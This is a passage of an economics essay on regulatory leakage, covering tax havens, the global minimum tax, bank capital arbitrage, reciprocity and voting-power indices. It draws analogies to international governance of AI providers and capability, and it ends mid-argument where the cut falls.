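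### Why the last haven is the most expensive

Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one agreement covering all havens would be better than a series of separate treaties. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010), in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, had already given a theoretical reason. In their model, the residents of one large country own all the capital, and two havens offer to hide it for a fee. Some capital always stays home. Some belongs to owners who are loyal to one haven, perhaps because they speak its language, and who will use it as long as its fee is no higher than the tax at home. The rest is mobile and goes wherever is cheapest.

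Suppose there are two havens and the tax at home is 0.30 per unit of capital. Out of a total of 1, each haven has 0.10 of loyal capital, 0.40 is mobile, and 0.40 never leaves home. A haven can always charge its loyal customers the full 0.30 and earn 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. It can lower its fee to attract the mobile capital, but its rival can undercut it. At a fee of 0.06, a haven that wins all the mobile capital earns 0.06 × (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.03, so neither haven will go lower. No pair of fixed fees is stable, so each haven sets its fee unpredictably between 0.06 and 0.30. Because of this competition, each earns 0.03 on average, the same as it could earn from loyal customers alone.

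If one haven closes, the remaining one has no rival. It can charge 0.30 to both its loyal customers and all the mobile capital, so it earns 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, five times as much as before.

The government could pay the havens to close. If it approaches them in turn, the first will accept 0.03, but the second will then be a monopolist and want 0.15, for a total of 0.18. If it instead offers each haven 0.03 on condition that both accept, the total is only 0.06, because a haven that refuses keeps its rival and goes on earning 0.03. Each haven might still refuse if it expected the other to refuse, but Elsayyad and Konrad point out that a very small payment to a haven that accepts alone would solve that problem.

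Closing the havens in turn costs so much that it is never worthwhile in this model. Closing both brings 0.60 of capital home, which yields 0.18 in tax. The owners of that capital used to pay 0.06 in fees, so they are worse off by 0.12. Let v be the value that the government places on a dollar of public revenue compared with a dollar of its residents' private income. It gains from paying the havens a total of B if

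0.18v − 0.12 > vB, which means B < 0.18 − 0.12/v.

With v = 3, the government would pay up to 0.14. That is enough for the joint offer but not for closing the havens in turn, and no value of v, however high, would justify paying 0.18. (The example requires v to be above 2. At lower values the government would respond to a single remaining haven by abolishing its tax. The requirement is much weaker when only a small share of capital can leave.)

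Stopping after one closure is worse still. The government pays the first haven 0.03 and collects 0.03 in tax from that haven's loyal customers, who now pay at home, so its budget is no better off. But the remaining haven now takes 0.15 in fees, which brings the two havens' total receipts from the country to 0.18, up from 0.06 before the campaign. This outcome is worse only if tax evaders' losses count as losses to the nation, and many finance ministers would not count them. A government that ignored those losses would see neither benefit nor harm in closing one haven.

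The order of closure matters when havens differ in size. Suppose the larger haven has 0.20 of loyal capital, the smaller one has 0.10, and mobile capital is still 0.40. While both are open, the larger earns 0.06 and the smaller 0.05.

| Method | First payment | Second payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint offer | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Larger haven first | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Smaller haven first | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

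The last haven to sign up will demand a monopolist's income in return. A larger haven has more loyal customers and would earn more as a monopolist, so it is cheaper to sign it up while it still has a competitor. Elsayyad and Konrad noted that the OECD's campaign had mostly done the opposite and signed up small havens first.

The G20 threatened havens instead of paying them, but the same logic applies, since a haven that would lose 0.15 by cooperating needs a harsher threat than one that would lose 0.03. The fit with events is looser in another respect, because the 12-treaty rule left nearly all havens open to customers from countries without a treaty, rather than closing some havens and leaving others open. Johannesen and Zucman observed deposits, not fees, so their data support the claim that holdouts gain customers but cannot show that holdouts also raise their prices.

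The same problem could arise with companies that rent out AI models. If every provider but one checked its customers, the last would get every customer who could not pass a check, and would be the hardest to persuade to start checking. Governments could imitate the joint offer with a treaty that takes effect only when every country on a named list has ratified it. But any country on the list could then block the treaty, and how much that matters depends on which others have joined, as in measures of voting power.

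### Reporting every account

Under the Common Reporting Standard, which governments agreed on in 2014, banks and other financial institutions identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and sales of assets to the local tax authority. That authority sends the information to the customer's home country every year, whether or not anyone suspects the customer of evading tax. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, records that 118 tax administrations took part by 2022, including those of the main offshore centres, and that their reports covered about €12.6 trillion.

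The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion fell by a factor of about three in ten years. Before the reforms, owners failed to declare more than 90% of offshore financial wealth. The estimate relies heavily on Denmark, where the tax administration gave researchers access to its data. Automatic exchange seems to have closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap there. Parrinello, who reviewed this research for the same laboratory, cautions that other countries may not do as well, since the results depend on the quality of the data they receive and their ability to use it. The threefold fall is therefore plausible for countries like Denmark, but it is a guess for the rest of the world.

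*Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that offshore wealth stayed at around 7% of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. After the 2009 treaties, the steady share was a sign that hidden money had moved to other havens. The share also held steady after automatic exchange, even though evasion fell sharply, because people kept their money abroad but their governments could now see it. Judging automatic exchange by the amount of money held offshore would therefore miss its effect. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by judging a duty to identify data-centre customers by how much computing moved home.

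The wealth that havens report under the standard is still about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold. Some of the difference comes from assets the standard does not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. Governments have started to extend reporting to real estate and crypto-assets, and they expect to begin exchanging this information in 2028.

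Other gaps exist within participating countries. A bank must report the owners of a company that only holds investments, but not the owners of an active business, and the customer first declares which kind of company it is. Banks may also leave reporting to clients that are investment funds or trust companies. Parrinello describes leaked records from an Isle of Man bank, where 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries fell outside the bank's own reporting. Some of the firms that had to report instead were controlled by the people whose wealth they were reporting. One group of researchers also found that the standard increased the return of money by up to 73% where a haven enforced it strictly, but had no measurable effect where enforcement was weak.

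The United States is the largest non-participant. Its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, requires foreign banks to report their American customers, but the United States gives only limited information in return. American banks do not have to identify or report the people behind company accounts. Godar and Vergara estimate that residents of Latin America keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. On paper, some form of automatic exchange covers 76% of the region's offshore wealth. If wealth in the United States is in practice still secret, the covered share drops to 44%.

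The shares of the world's offshore wealth held in the United States, Britain and the Asian centres have grown since 2006, while Switzerland's has declined. Some of that growth may be money that moved from stricter places. But the shift alone does not prove this, because Britain and most Asian centres take part in the exchange, and Asia has many more rich people than it had in 2006.

A country must normally be able to send information in order to receive it, and many poorer countries cannot afford the systems this requires. Automatic exchange misses 37% of sub-Saharan Africa's offshore wealth and 48% of the Middle East and North Africa's, but covers nearly all of Europe's and North America's. A count of more than 100 participants does not show this gap, because the people most exposed to evasion live in the countries that are missing.

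### A tax that follows the profit

Companies use havens too, usually by recording profits there. In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The agreement included a way to tax profits recorded in places that refused to cooperate.

Suppose a German group has a subsidiary in a haven that earns 100 and pays 5 in tax. Leaving aside an allowance for real activity such as staff and buildings, the group has paid 10 less than the 15 percent minimum requires. The haven can collect the 10 through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it under the income inclusion rule, which taxes a parent company on its subsidiaries' low-taxed profits. If Germany had no such rule, other countries where the group operates could use the undertaxed profits rule. The African Tax Administration Forum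 (ATAF) explains that these countries refuse the group tax deductions, or make an equivalent adjustment, until they have recovered the shortfall.

This removes most of the advantage of being the last haven. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, a holdout profits from everyone else's cooperation. Under the minimum tax, the group owes the 10 wherever it books the profit, so if a haven declines to collect it, another country will. No country has to adopt the tax, but members of the OECD-led negotiations agreed to let others apply it. Several havens have therefore chosen to collect the tax themselves. Speck (2026) reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect substantial windfalls, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. Speck also asks whether havens will go back to competing through tax incentives and other rules.

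Exceptions had already weakened the global minimum tax before the United States objected. The EU Tax Observatory calculated that they had halved its expected revenue, which was originally close to 10% of worldwide corporate tax receipts. Some American firms, including Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard, still paid extra under it in certain countries for 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026).

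### The American exemption

The backstop rules worked against a small haven because it had no way to retaliate, but the United States had several. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. His administration then threatened countries that applied the tax, and Republicans in Congress proposed a "revenge tax" on investors from countries that used certain tax measures (Brookings, 2026). The G7 countries gave way in June 2025. In January 2026 all 147 jurisdictions in the negotiations accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement.

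The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) lets a group whose ultimate parent is in a qualifying country choose to be exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, for all its operations worldwide, from 2026 on. Domestic top-up taxes still apply. To qualify, a country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% based on companies' published accounts, and a broad tax on their foreign income. There must also be no material risk that its multinationals will pay less than 15% overall, either at home or abroad. Only the United States has qualified so far, though other countries may apply in 2027 or 2028.

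If the group in the example were American, the haven could still collect the missing 10. But if the haven chose not to, no other country could collect it under the two backstop rules, and the group would owe only whatever the United States charged.

The United States may tax a company's foreign profits less than the global rules would. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, give the example of a company that earns 100 in each of two foreign countries and pays 20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. The global rules apply to each country separately, so the company owes another 15 for the second. The American system adds the company's foreign profits together, so the high tax in one country partly makes up for the lack of tax in the other. Even at a rate of 15%, the company would owe only 10 more, and the actual American rate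 is slightly lower, at 12.6 to 14%. An American group therefore has more reason than a German one to keep a subsidiary in a haven. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) criticises the agreement for giving the United States a competitive advantage.

Defenders reply that the American system is not obviously weaker. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, argues that it may be stricter, because it gives less credit for foreign taxes and no longer has an allowance for real activity. The group adds that without a deal, some American companies could have paid tax twice on the same income. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* presents the exemption as a matter of sovereignty, with each country free to tax business inside its own borders. In the OECD's *International community agrees way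 forward on global minimum tax package* (2025), Secretary-General Mathias Cormann welcomed the package for making tax more certain and protecting countries' tax bases.

Other critics think the deal binds the United States too tightly. An article in Bloomberg Tax, *US' Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026), points out that Congress could lose the exemption for American companies if it cut their taxes too far. The German research institute ZEW had argued in 2025 that the minimum tax could work only if it was truly international, and that the European Union should suspend it until then.

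The best argument for the deal is probably that the alternatives were worse. Milin and Georges call it a regrettable setback but prefer it to the collapse of the minimum tax or to American retaliation. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reports that by September 2026 Trump had dropped his threats and several other countries had gone ahead with the tax. Nobody yet knows how much revenue the exemption loses. In May, Parker (2026) wrote in *Tax News & Views International Weekly* that the amount was still unclear.

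Much now depends on whether havens keep their domestic top-up taxes. Before the exemption, a haven that repealed its top-up tax would have attracted nobody, because another government would have collected the money. Now repeal could attract American groups. But a top-up tax keeps its recognised status only if it treats all groups alike, so a haven could not exempt American groups and keep taxing the rest. It would have to give up its revenue from European and Asian groups too, so repeal makes sense only for a haven whose business is mostly American. The negotiating countries are due to review the arrangement by 2029 and have agreed to look for two warning signs: profits rising in low-tax places without a top-up tax, and companies changing their corporate structure to reach low-tax outcomes, for instance by moving their legal headquarters.

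## How bank lending moved around national rules

A foreign bank in London could escape British capital rules without leaving the city, because the legal form of its London office determined which country's regulator set its capital requirements. Economists have measured how much lending moved outside British rules this way. Their results are useful for AI because an AI company can also serve the same customers through different legal entities.

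### One city, two regulators

A capital requirement sets how much shareholders' money a bank needs for the loans it makes. If the requirement is 10%, a bank with £10 of shareholders' money can make £100 of ordinary loans, funding the other £90 from deposits and borrowing. Shareholders take the first losses when loans go bad, so a higher requirement makes the bank safer. It also makes lending more expensive, because shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors.

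A Canadian bank can open in London through a subsidiary, which is a British company with its own capital, or through a branch, which is part of the Canadian bank and has no separate capital. The British regulator sets the subsidiary's capital requirement. The Canadian regulator sets the requirement for the Canadian bank as a whole, including its London branch. A branch and a subsidiary may compete for the same London borrower.

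Between 1998 and 2007, the British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank. These minimums ranged from 8 to 23% and averaged 10.8%, while regulators elsewhere typically required 8% from all their banks. When the FSA raised one bank's minimum, the minimum for foreign banks' branches in Britain stayed the same.

### How much of the British tightening leaked

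*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) examines loans to businesses outside the financial sector, using confidential quarterly reports from 104 banks that the FSA regulated and 173 foreign branches that it did not.

Aiyar and colleagues first had to show that the FSA's decisions caused the changes in lending. A regulator might raise a bank's minimum because its loans are going bad, and the bank might cut its lending for the same reason. But the FSA paid little attention to banks' finances when it set the minimums. It mostly examined how banks organised their management, systems and reporting, as its chairman noted in a review after the financial crisis. This was probably poor supervision, but it made the effect of the minimums easier to isolate. The researchers also found that a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its minimum. To allow for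 changes in demand for loans, they tracked employment in the 14 sectors the banks lent to.

When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital ratio by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. Arithmetic gives a similar figure. At a minimum of 10.8%, £10.80 of capital supports £100 of loans, but at 11.8% it supports only about £91.50. A bank that raised no new capital and had none above the minimum would therefore have to cut its loans by about 8.5%. The banks adjusted mostly by lending less.

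Banks generally held more capital than the minimum, but the requirement still constrained them because they wanted to keep a cushion above it. There is some evidence that banks with larger cushions cut their lending more, perhaps because they found it harder to raise new capital. Anyone who assumed that a bank already above the new minimum would not react would have overestimated q, the share of activity that needed no change. Someone could make the same mistake about an AI company that tests more than the law requires but bases its own standard on the law.

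To measure leakage, Aiyar and colleagues compared each branch with a group of regulated banks that lent to the same sectors. For every 1% by which the FSA's decisions reduced the group's lending, the branch's lending rose by about 3%. But the branches were much smaller, with average loans of £630 million, compared with £9.5 billion for the regulated banks. A 1% cut by all 104 regulated banks would remove about £9.9 billion, and a 3% rise at all 173 branches would add back about £3.3 billion, so leakage, L, was about one third.

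This is well below the near-complete shifting that the deposit figures suggested after the tax treaties. A saver can move a deposit with a few instructions, but a lender has to know the borrower, write a detailed contract and watch what happens to the money. The branches already had staff in London who could do this.

The true leakage was probably above one third, because the estimate leaves out loans from banks abroad and money companies raised by selling bonds. Preliminary work by the same researchers also suggested that loans moved more between a banking group's subsidiary and branch in Britain than between unrelated banks. A borrower could then stay with the same group, and only the legal entity making the loan would change.

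The initial fall in lending may overstate the effect of a general tightening. When only one bank's minimum rises, that bank is at a disadvantage against its British competitors, which would not happen if all their minimums rose together. Aiyar and colleagues thought this was a minor problem because the FSA's changes tended to come at the same time. They also warned against applying the one-third figure to other countries or later years, since leakage depends on how large the branches are.

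### Light rules are not enough to make a haven

In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) asked which countries attract the lending that strict rules discourage. They combined data on lending by banks from 26 mostly rich countries to 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007 with surveys of each country's bank rules. The surveys covered capital, audits, supervisors' powers and the businesses banks could enter.

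Lending grew faster from strictly regulated countries and towards lightly regulated ones. Other things being equal, lending from abroad to the country with the fewest limits on banks' activities could be expected to grow about 2.6% a year faster than lending to the country with the most. This is a large effect compared with the average growth rate of 2.9%. But an increase of one standard deviation in creditors' legal rights, a fairly ordinary difference between countries, went with growth about 6% faster.

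Banks want to be repaid as well as lightly regulated, and light regulation attracted much more lending when the recipient country was developed, protected property and creditors well, and had good systems for sharing information about borrowers.

Whether the rules caused the lending patterns is less certain here than in the British study. Governments may change their rules in response to foreign lending, or adopt light regulation along with other policies that banks like. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by using characteristics such as latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence to predict a country's rules. This works only if, after controlling for the other variables, these characteristics affect bank lending through regulation alone. That is a strong assumption, because geography and history affect much else in an economy.

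Still, the pattern makes sense, because an owner of expensive assets would be unwise to send them to a country where a court might not return them. It also narrows the list of likely havens, since a rich country with dependable courts and light rules is a more serious gap than a poor country with no rules. This probably applies to an AI company choosing where to put billions of dollars' worth of chips. It applies much less to someone who needs a downloaded model and a rented server for a week, and has little to lose if the local courts are bad.

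Houston and colleagues suggested starting international coordination with the large developed economies, because the effect was strongest there. That would be easier than bringing 120 governments together, but large economies are also best able to refuse, as the United States did over the minimum tax.

### Whether the lending that moves is riskier

The one-third estimate measures the amount of lending that moved, which may have been more or less risky than the lending that stayed. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, studied this in 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking system. They matched 9,617 firms with the banks in their towns. In the Czech Republic, for example, they could compare towns dominated by a Belgian-owned bank with towns dominated by an Austrian-owned one. Both banks faced the same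 Czech rules, but their parent banks faced different rules at home.

Almost all these foreign banks were subsidiaries, yet rules in the parent bank's country still affected their lending. Some home countries kept banks out of businesses such as insurance, securities and property. Firms without audited accounts were 6.9% less likely to be refused credit where the local banks' home countries were at the 75th percentile of strictness than where they were at the 25th. Firms with audited accounts showed no clear difference. Lenders know less about unaudited firms, so Ongena and colleagues concluded that the banks were taking abroad some of the risk they could not take at home.

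Banks protected from competition by home regulation lent more cautiously abroad, perhaps because they had secure profits to lose. Stricter capital rules went with riskier foreign lending only where home supervision was weak, and even then the result was clear in only one of three versions of the test. In a later version of the study, Ongena and colleagues described the capital effect as weaker than the others. They could not see which bank had refused which firm, so they had to infer this from the banks present in each town.

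A more recent study, *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), found that lending moved towards safer borrowers. It examined agreements under which national supervisors share information or inspect banks together. Such agreements typically cover only about a quarter of an affected banking group's operations, and groups shift activity towards the rest. When a new agreement restricted a group in one country, its subsidiaries in other countries made larger and cheaper loans, mainly to financially sound companies and existing customers. The estimated increase is implausibly large, at nearly two standard deviations in lending for a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

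The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Beck and colleagues examined syndicated loans, made jointly by several banks and averaging $230 million, while Ongena and colleagues examined mostly small firms. So k in the net-effect formula seems to depend on who moves.

Beck and colleagues also found that the companies receiving the loans invested more and earned higher profits. They did not conclude that arbitrage is good overall, because it may still make the banking system less stable. But a country that gains investment from a gap in supervision has a reason to leave the gap in place, even if other countries share the cost of a later banking crisis.

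### Rules on lenders and rules on loans

Some bank rules are much harder to avoid than others. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015), in *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, compared capital requirements with lending standards, such as a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. A capital requirement applies to the lender, so if Britain raises it for British banks, a home buyer can borrow from a foreign branch that has not had to raise more capital. But if Britain caps mortgages at 80% of a house's value, the cap applies to the loan itself. The foreign branch may not lend 95% either, so the buyer can't avoid the cap by changing banks.

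In data for 38 countries from 2005 to 2013, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts found that foreign banks' lending to households and companies grew about 1.3 percentage points faster per quarter after a country tightened its capital rules. When a country tightened lending standards instead, this lending grew about 0.3 points faster, which could easily have been due to chance.

These two figures differ by about one point, but if their errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.3 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. A second test is more convincing. After capital tightening, foreign lending grew about 3.3 points faster where foreign banks operated entirely through branches, and hardly changed where they operated entirely through subsidiaries. Subsidiaries have to follow the host country's capital rules, so we would expect this pattern if the gap in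 the rules caused the lending.

A government cannot always replace a rule on lenders with a rule on loans. A mortgage limit prevents some bad loans, but it does not give a bank more capital to survive the bad loans it has already made. The government also has to watch everyone who sells mortgages in its market, including firms it does not otherwise supervise. Borrowers may also turn to credit that the rule does not define as a mortgage.

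### How reciprocity closes the gap

Bank regulators made one kind of capital rule depend on where the borrower is. The Basel Committee, in which regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, created a "countercyclical" buffer after the 2008 crisis. When lending in a country grows dangerously fast, its regulator can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their assets, weighted by risk, and lift the requirement in a downturn. Under reciprocity, regulators in other countries apply the same rate to their own banks' loans to borrowers there.

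The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* bases the calculation on the location of the borrower. Suppose Britain sets the buffer at 2% and Canada sets it at zero. A Canadian bank with 30% of its private-sector lending in Britain and 70% in Canada needs a buffer of

0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 0% = 0.6%

of its total risk-weighted assets. If those assets are £100 billion, it needs £600 million of extra capital. It gains nothing by moving a British loan from its London subsidiary to its London branch, or to Toronto, because the borrower is still in Britain.

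Britain sets the rate, but the Canadian regulator enforces it, so Britain doesn't have to send inspectors to Canada. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) states that no power passes from one country to another. The home regulator, here Canada's, may demand more than the host country's rate but not less. Reciprocity also makes the host, here Britain, more willing to act, since its own banks have less reason to complain that foreign competitors have an advantage.

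Members of the committee must apply each other's buffers only up to 2.5%. If a country sets a higher buffer, the excess applies to its domestic banks and to foreign banks' local subsidiaries, but regulators elsewhere do not have to apply it to their banks' branches there. Countries outside the committee take part voluntarily. The obligation also does not cover minimums for individual banks like those the FSA set. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts argued for wider and more automatic reciprocity because foreign lending increased soon after a rule changed, so slow negotiations would come too late.

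The Basel Committee's buffer took full effect in January 2019. The British data end in 2007 and Reinhardt and Sowerbutts's in 2013, so these studies explain why reciprocity should reduce leakage but do not test whether it has.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The lesson about legal entities applies well to AI. A rule for developers incorporated in country A resembles a capital requirement, because customers can turn to a developer incorporated elsewhere or to a foreign affiliate of the same one. A rule for every model offered to people in country A, wherever the developer is incorporated, resembles a mortgage limit, and the European Union's AI Act partly takes this form. British banking groups moved loans between their own offices, which suggests that AI duties should apply to a whole corporate group rather than to whichever subsidiary signs the contract.

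The comparison with bank lending applies only partly to AI. Lending moved quickly in London because the branches were already open and could take on more business. Under a rule on AI services, business will probably move fastest where unregulated suppliers already have a good enough model, spare computing power and a way to reach the same customers. Training a new frontier model is more like building a bank from nothing, and the chips it needs are much scarcer than money.

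Finished software spreads more easily than money. A branch that lends £1 million cannot lend the same £1 million to someone else at the same time, and this limit helped keep leakage to a third. An open-weight model can go to a thousand users as easily as to one, and no regulator can recall the copies. Leakage in AI could be much lower than the British figure for training and much higher for the use of published models, so that figure is not an estimate of either.

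The harm a bank may cause by lending can also be roughly measured in money, because a bad loan produces a financial loss, much of which falls on the lender. Regulators can then weight each loan by its risk. An AI provider may charge the same few cents for help with a recipe as for help with an attack on a hospital, so counting the revenue that moves abroad would not measure the danger that moves with it.

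Reciprocity is harder to copy for AI because bank regulators can average a 2% buffer and a zero buffer, but two countries' safety tests have no obvious average. A workable version might let country C choose the tests for models available to its residents, while country A makes its own developers run them and checks the results. Country A would need legal access to the developers' records and inspectors who understand the models. Bank supervisors had comparable access and expertise long before Basel III, along with regular reports on who had lent how much to whom.

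Country A would also need a reason to help. Canada applies Britain's buffer partly because Britain will apply Canada's. Most countries that use AI have no frontier developer of their own, so they can't offer the same help in return. They would have to offer something else, such as access to their markets, or persuade the developers' home governments that the tests protect people there too.

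## Finding the jurisdictions that decide the outcome

A jurisdiction is pivotal if its participation turns a failing safeguard into a working one, given who else takes part. One developer's home government may be pivotal. Researchers who study voting have a precise method for finding the pivotal members of a group, and negotiators could use it for AI treaties.

### Counting the groups that need each member

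Let S be the group of jurisdictions taking part in a safeguard, and let v(S) be 1 if the safeguard works with that group and 0 if it fails. A jurisdiction i outside the group is pivotal for it if

v(S) = 0 and v(S + i) = 1

Suppose four jurisdictions hold all the world's capability to build some dangerous system: A has 70%, B 15%, C 10% and D 5%. The safeguard works only if its members hold at least 80%. B, C and D have only 30% between them, so the safeguard can't work without A. It works if A joins with B (85%) or C (80%), but not if A joins with only D (75%).

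Six groups succeed: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is decisive in all six, because each would fail if A left. B is decisive in two (AB and ABD) and C in two (AC and ACD), so they have equal power even though B has 50% more capability than C. D is decisive in none, so whether it signs never changes the outcome.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf turned such counts into an index in 1965 by dividing each count by the total. The total here is ten, so A has 60% of the power, B and C have 20% each, and D has none. Lionel Penrose had proposed a similar measure in 1946, the probability that a voter would decide the result if everyone voted by tossing a coin. The three jurisdictions other than A can vote in eight ways, and A decides the result in six of them, or 75%. B and C each decide it in 25% of cases.

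Felsenthal and Machover warn in *A Priori Voting Power* (2003) that the Banzhaf index can compare members only under the same rule. If the safeguard needed 100% of capability, D's index would rise sharply to 25%, the same as every other member's, but D would be decisive only if the other three had all joined, a chance of one in eight. They also point out that a powerless voter is on the winning side half the time by luck, so a small country that signs a successful treaty may look more influential than it was.

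From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg was in D's position for some decisions of the Council of Ministers of what later became the European Union. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Many decisions needed 12 of the 17 votes. When the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, 12 votes were enough, and Luxembourg's vote never mattered because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and could never total exactly 11. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that Luxembourg's vote could matter when the Council acted without a Commission proposal, because four of the six countries also had to agree. Germany, France and Italy then had enough votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

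If an AI treaty required a minimum number of ratifications, small countries would have power over whether it took effect, but its success would depend on where the AI capability is.

Small errors in the threshold matter, and nobody is likely to know a real threshold to within five points. This table gives the number of groups in which each jurisdiction is decisive.

| Share the safeguard needs | A (70%) | B (15%) | C (10%) | D (5%) |
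|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D is irrelevant at a threshold of 80% but as powerful as B at 75%, so the finding about D depends on a small difference in the threshold. The finding that nothing works without A holds at every threshold in the table.

The index also treats each government's decision as a coin toss, which it isn't. Felsenthal and Machover accept this, and distinguish the power a rule gives a voter from the power the voter actually has. Suppose B and C are each 90% likely to join, but A is only 20% likely to. A's decision settles the matter 99% of the time. B's does so only when A joins and C refuses, which happens 2% of the time. A diplomat who knew these odds should spend nearly all her effort on A, much more than the index implies.

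Smaller countries can gain power by acting together. If B, C and D agree to join or stay out as a bloc, deciding by majority vote, A can no longer succeed with just one of them. If each country votes by coin toss, A's chance of being decisive falls from 75% to 50%. D's rises from zero to 25%, the same as B's and C's, because D decides the bloc's position whenever B and C disagree. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* does the same calculation for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which often took common positions. Treating them as a bloc raises Luxembourg's chance from zero to almost 19%.

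### Three ways that national efforts combine

The four-jurisdiction example assumes that a safeguard fails completely below a threshold, which isn't true of every harm. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes three ways separate efforts can combine into a shared benefit. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains them with city walls. Under total effort, the strength of a single wall depends on the sum of the builders' work. Under the weakest-link rule, attackers climb over wherever the wall is lowest. Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

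All three occur with AI. Reducing everyday fraud depends mostly on total effort, because whatever each country prevents lowers the world's total. An attacker who needs only one supplier of a capable model creates a weakest-link problem. Repairing a flaw in widely used software is a best-shot problem, because one good repair can protect everyone who installs it.

Suppose each jurisdiction gets a score from 0 to 10 for its protection against a harm. A scores 9, B 8, C 7 and D 2. In the table, total effort is the average score weighted by capability.

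| Situation | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.3 | 2 | 9 |
| D improves from 2 to 7 | 8.55 | 7 | 9 |
| A improves from 9 to 10 instead | 9.0 | 2 | 10 |

Under total effort, no single country decides the result, and each matters roughly in proportion to its share of the capability. D's signature, which was worthless under the 80% threshold, now helps a little. Under the weakest-link rule, D decides the result, although it has only 5% of the capability. A country with no capable model and no means of getting one can't be the weakest link, however lax its laws are. Under the best-shot rule, A decides the result, and nobody would be less safe if D did nothing.

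Varian also worked out how hard each participant will try when it considers only its own interests. It chooses its effort, x, to maximise

v × P(F) − c × x

where v is what the participant gains if protection holds, c is the cost of a unit of effort, F is everyone's combined effort and P(F) is the chance that protection holds. To put numbers on this, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). A country acting alone then stops when P reaches 1 − c/v. If one country gains 8 for each unit of cost, it will go as far as 87.5%. A country that gains only 2 will stop at 50%.

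Under the total-effort and best-shot rules, the keener country makes all the effort and protection is 87.5%. Under the weakest-link rule, the keener country has no reason to do more than the other, so protection is 50% at best. If a third country, which gains only 1.25, becomes able to cause the harm, that maximum drops to 20%. This is worrying for AI because the number of countries with a capable model is likely to grow.

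Hirshleifer was more optimistic. He found that people come closer to the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, since nobody can leave the work to someone else. But the ideal also takes more resources to reach, because everyone has to contribute.

The type of harm also affects who should be liable. Lawyers' rule of thumb is to put the duty on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost. In Varian's model, this works when safety depends on total effort. When safety depends on the weakest link, he recommends a standard of care that everyone must meet.

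### How much capability remains outside

Whether a weak link matters depends on residual capacity. Electricity regulators measure something similar when they check whether a power company can dictate prices. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, set out the method for California's grid operator:

residual supply index = (total supply − largest seller's supply) / total demand

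In the peak hour of 2002, California needed 48,070 megawatts and suppliers could provide 49,474. Without the largest supplier's 4,424 megawatts, 45,050 would have been left, which gives an index of 0.94. That supplier was pivotal because the state could not have met its needs without it. The same grid operator, CAISO, subtracts several suppliers at once to test whether they are jointly pivotal (CAISO 2019).

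For AI, the corresponding ratio would be:

residual capacity ratio = capacity outside the safeguard / capacity the harmful act needs

Nobody has tested this adaptation on AI. A high number is good in electricity because buyers have other suppliers, but bad in AI because an attacker has them too. At 1 or above, the harmful act remains feasible.

In the four-jurisdiction example, a threshold of 80% fits an act that needs slightly more than 20 of the world's 100 units of capacity, say 21. If A and B take part, 15 units remain outside, which is too few for the act (a ratio of 0.71). If A and D take part, 25 units remain outside, which is enough (a ratio of 1.19).

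These figures assume outsiders can pool their capacity. Rival governments or companies often can't or won't, and then the amount needed should be compared with the capacity of the largest single outsider. In that case A could make the safeguard work alone, because B's 15 units are fewer than the 21 needed. But the amount needed may shrink. Suppose better methods halve it every year while everyone's capacity stays the same.

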